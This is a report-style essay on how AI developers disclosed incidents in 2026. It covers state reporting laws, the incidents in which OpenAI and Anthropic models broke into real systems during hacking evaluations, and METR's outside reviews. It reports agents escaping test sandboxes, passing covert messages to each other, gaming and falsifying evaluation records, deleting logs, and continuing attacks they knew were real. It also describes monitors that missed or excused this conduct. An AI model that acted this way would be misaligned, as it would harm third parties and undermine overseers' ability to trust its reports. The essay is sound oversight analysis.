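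Secrecy limits how much these reports can build public trust. Saeri and colleagues note that the incident reports California receives are not public, so a developer can obey the law by telling only the state about a failure. Confidentiality may encourage frankness, as it does in aviation, and it keeps details from attackers. But if the public can't see whether a developer has filed a report, it can't tell whether the developer had a year without incidents or a year with serious ones. If the state published even the number of incidents for each developer, people would have some reason to believe a company that said it had none.

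The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, and its rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that expected to lose a large contract by admitting an incident could easily lose more by reporting it than by paying the fine. The law has more effect by increasing the damage to trust if a hidden incident is discovered. Once reporting is compulsory, people are more likely to see hiding an incident as dishonest rather than as poor judgement, and the experiments on apology suggest that dishonesty is much harder to forgive. California also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes hidden incidents more likely to come out.

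Illinois's audits will reduce reliance on the developer's word, because someone independent has to check. But the developer writes the safety framework that the auditor checks it against. A developer that promises "appropriate" monitoring can meet its commitment more easily than one that promises to detect a break-in within a day. Unless the state or the auditors set a minimum standard, a developer could get a better audit result by making vaguer promises.

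## The 2026 break-ins by AI models and what outsiders could check

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how much to tell the public about serious failures. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and its definition of an incident left a lot to the companies' judgement.

Models from both companies had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Developers run these tests without some of the safeguards they put on public products, because they want to learn the most a model can do. The companies intended the models to attack only practice targets.

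### OpenAI's two accounts

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Willison notes that the company didn't yet know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had done it.

OpenAI (2026) titled its statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", leaving out whose models caused the incident. In the text, OpenAI identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, then its newest public model, and a more capable unreleased one. It said they had escaped an isolated test environment and taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. It said much less about how its own controls had failed.

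Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that people in the industry soon demanded more details from OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for "far more details". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wanted a detailed transcript showing how the lead agent had justified its behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted 13 points to investigate. OpenAI's July statement had quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Fortune (2026) reported that by 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report with OpenAI's help, and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its own statement.

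On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, which it summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This account was much less flattering. The trouble had begun in May, when agents meant to work alone found a way to leave one another messages on a message board and reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. But the leaders handling a related outage in early July didn't know about the message board, so they repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. The agents then set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face.

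In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", although it credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on its own systems. The quoted claim was true, but OpenAI left out the dates that would have shown how late the discovery was, and a reader could easily have concluded that it had caught its models during the attack. According to the dates released in August, OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

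Forlini also noted that OpenAI's technical report still didn't include the prompt given to the agents, any code, or the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's shorter report did include code and evidence from its systems. The missing examples matter little, because OpenAI quoted several messages in its blog post the same day. The unpublished prompt matters more, because without its exact words outsiders can't test whether clearer instructions would have kept the agents within bounds.

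### What METR and Redwood could inspect

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with Greenblatt, who had posted the 13 points. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

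They also gave a different motive from the one in OpenAI's July statement. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. Some experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. This is more disturbing than a search for answers, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish it.

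The investigators could check what the agents did much better than what OpenAI did. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the early signs in May and a later episode in which the agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. Someone judging OpenAI's competence would most want answers to these questions. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier called for investigations of root causes, with enough access for outsiders to search a model's training data for similar behaviour. This investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

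OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR stated at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The exceptions included some details of how the main model was trained. OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The statement is valuable because readers know roughly what is missing. But it covers only what OpenAI removed from the answers, and the questions OpenAI had ruled out beforehand may have been more important.

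METR also disclosed possible sources of bias in its own work. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It had also been aware that its conduct might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. METR wrote that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

A company under outside investigation may hand over only the less damaging evidence. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After METR pointed out that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI therefore can't have held back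 many of the transcripts from those days unless it also removed messages from the record it supplied, and METR found no sign of that.

The outside investigators couldn't read everything they received because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol's descriptions of the agents' conduct were sometimes too charitable, and couldn't rule out that some were deliberately false.

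### How Anthropic changed its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, found three break-ins the next day, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the internet accessible. One model took passwords and data from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. A third broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

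The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins, and it was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic therefore had more choice about going public than OpenAI did, which makes its disclosure better evidence of honesty. But it was still under some pressure to disclose, because after OpenAI's announcement people were bound to ask other developers whether the same thing had happened to them, and the victims could have talked.

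Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model during a test. This explanation was embarrassing for Anthropic's staff and for the partner that built the tests. But it was also reassuring, because a company can close an open internet connection in a day, and Anthropic attributed the problem more to the testing setup than to the model it sells.

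A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security "as well as two alignment issues". One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also volunteered some faults in how it trained its models. During a pause in the spring, it had found problems in over 10% of its training environments. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated monitors' correct warnings about flawed environments. In some runs, Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

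On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had relied only on Claude's own statements about its beliefs. Its researchers had since rerun the models from various points in the incidents while changing the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software, behaved much as before when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So a sincere belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain what it did.

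The reruns weakened a second reassurance. In July, Anthropic had said that the most recent of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real, and had given this as one reason for "cautious optimism". In most of the reruns, that model kept attacking. Anthropic now thought the earlier stop might have been luck.

The September post contained other bad news. The model that attacked the similarly named company had deleted records, which the July post hadn't mentioned. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also carried out a fourth break-in, in January.

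Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed this break-in because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore exposed the failure before METR had read any transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. There is reason for some caution about that result. Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged, and Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5's reasoning would have led one of the company's new automated monitors to wrongly conclude that nothing real was at stake.

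Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, since few outsiders could have made it. Others could have questioned its account of the Mythos 5 incident, because it had published the transcript, but only Anthropic could rerun the internal research model. Anthropic also knew that METR would soon see the evidence. Companies have a selfish reason to correct their mistakes first when they expect an examiner to see them. This is a good argument for having examiners.

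### Worry or marketing

Sceptics who dismiss such disclosures as marketing could cite examples from both companies. In its July statement, OpenAI referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. The news story *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) covered both Anthropic's response to its incidents and its new monitoring system for business customers.

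Anthropic also used its July post to compare itself with OpenAI, listing four ways in which its own incidents were different:

- It had found them itself, and the affected organisations hadn't noticed.
- Its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to escape.
- The failure was closer to an operational one than to misalignment.
- Its most recent model had stopped.

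The third claim no longer held by the middle of September, and the reruns undermined the fourth. Even the first was slightly overstated, because Anthropic hadn't yet reached one of the three organisations and couldn't know what that organisation had noticed. After investigating for only a week, a company has little basis for saying that its failure is better than a rival's.

But marketing doesn't explain most of what the companies disclosed. Anthropic stressed that Claude had used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, which does little to promote its hacking skills. OpenAI gained nothing commercially by revealing that a team had seen warning signs in May. Readers can take these admissions seriously even if they discount the promotional passages.

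### Comparing the disclosures

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke first | Hugging Face reported the attack; OpenAI then identified itself as the source | Anthropic |
| Time from finding the cause to telling the public | One day | Six days for the first three incidents |
| Time the problem went on before discovery | About eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access to the alert on 19 July | Up to three months for the first three incidents; about seven for the fourth |
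| Least flattering admission | A team had seen early signs in May | Checks before release gave no warning |
| Changes to the account | Two updates in July, then a much fuller report in August | A new explanation, with a statement of what had been wrong with the old one |
| What outsiders could inspect | METR and Redwood saw about 1,300 transcripts over six days, within limits OpenAI set | The public could read one transcript; METR's agreement gave it wide access for at least eight weeks |

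Research on disclosing first suggests that Anthropic would get more credit for honesty than OpenAI. But some of that advantage was luck, because OpenAI could hardly be first to disclose an attack the victim had already noticed. Anthropic didn't always disclose first either. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

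Anthropic corrected itself better than OpenAI did. It said which claim it no longer believed and why it had made it. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner, but readers had to compare the two accounts themselves to see how the July statement had misled them about who noticed first.

OpenAI gave outsiders access sooner. An independent account of its agents' behaviour was public 36 days after the company admitted responsibility, whereas Anthropic had only just signed its agreement with METR when it published its September assessment. But Anthropic's agreement was broader. It covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, allowed employees to share confidential information, and could be extended if both sides agreed.

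### Whether the disclosures changed trust

No poll or sales figure isolates the effect of these disclosures on trust in either company. The polls of trust in particular AI brands date from the spring, and the autumn polls covered AI in general. Favourable views of AI rose slightly between September and early October, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in that period, and that or many other things could have caused the rise. The strong demand for Anthropic's shares in November doesn't isolate the effect either.

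Even a well-timed poll about Anthropic would have had trouble separating the effect of the admission from that of the failure, because most people learned of both at once. Researchers could better test the effect of an admission by showing a random half of a sample only Anthropic's July explanation, and the other half that explanation followed by the September correction. If the second group thought Anthropic more honest but its models less safe, the correction would have moved both judgments in the right direction. If they thought Anthropic less honest, a company in the same position would learn that leaving a mistaken explanation uncorrected is safer for its reputation.

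### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An incident report covers one failure, but developers also make general claims about how safe they are. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the chance that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions as "low", up from "very low". The company broke its argument into separate claims, gave many of them a rough likelihood such as "somewhat unlikely", and listed ways it could be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes. This is much closer to calibrated disclosure than a bare assurance of safety would be.

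In October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make its models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

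Both sides called the risk "low", but their disagreement about why matters. Good safeguards might keep the risk low as models improve, but if it is low only because the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, it will rise with each more capable version unless something else changes. METR's review therefore doesn't support reading "low risk" as evidence that Anthropic has its models under control.

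Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding these examples, but the public version gave readers too favourable a picture of its monitoring.

The review was brief and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review but did not block it or redact any of it, which is to its credit given how critical the review was. Still, because Anthropic had a veto, readers can't be sure what they would have seen if the findings had been worse.

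In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

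The better access came with heavier redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to report its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR therefore knew far more than before, but the public had to take more of its conclusions on trust.

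People disagree about how far METR deserves that trust. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove those supervisors.

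METR's reviews partly answer the charge about independence, because an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have called the company's report "far from adequate". The charge about power remains, because METR can criticise Anthropic in public but can't make it hand over a document or fix a safeguard.

### Signs of calibrated disclosure

Two companies' disclosures are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest some signs that a disclosure is calibrated rather than strategic:

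1. The developer gives the dates that make it look worst, including when the problem began and when an employee first saw a sign of it.
2. It separates what the model did from why the model did it. Records can settle what happened within days, but the cause may take weeks of experiments to find, so readers should be wary of a confident, reassuring explanation in the first announcement.
3. It admits faults that don't advertise the product and that no victim or journalist was about to reveal.
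4. It explains how it looked for other incidents and what its search could have missed.
5. When its account changes, it identifies which earlier statement was wrong.
6. Outside examiners can publish without its permission, and can say which questions it ruled out as well as what it redacted.
7. Examiners who have seen the private evidence are about as reassured as people who have read only the public version. If they are regularly less reassured, the developer is publishing the more comfortable part of what it knows.

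A developer that only wanted to look candid could fake several of these, for example by confessing a few harmless faults or publicizing its correction of a trivial error. The last two are harder to fake because they depend on what someone else reports, so readers should give them the most weight, provided the examiner doesn't rely on the developer's goodwill.
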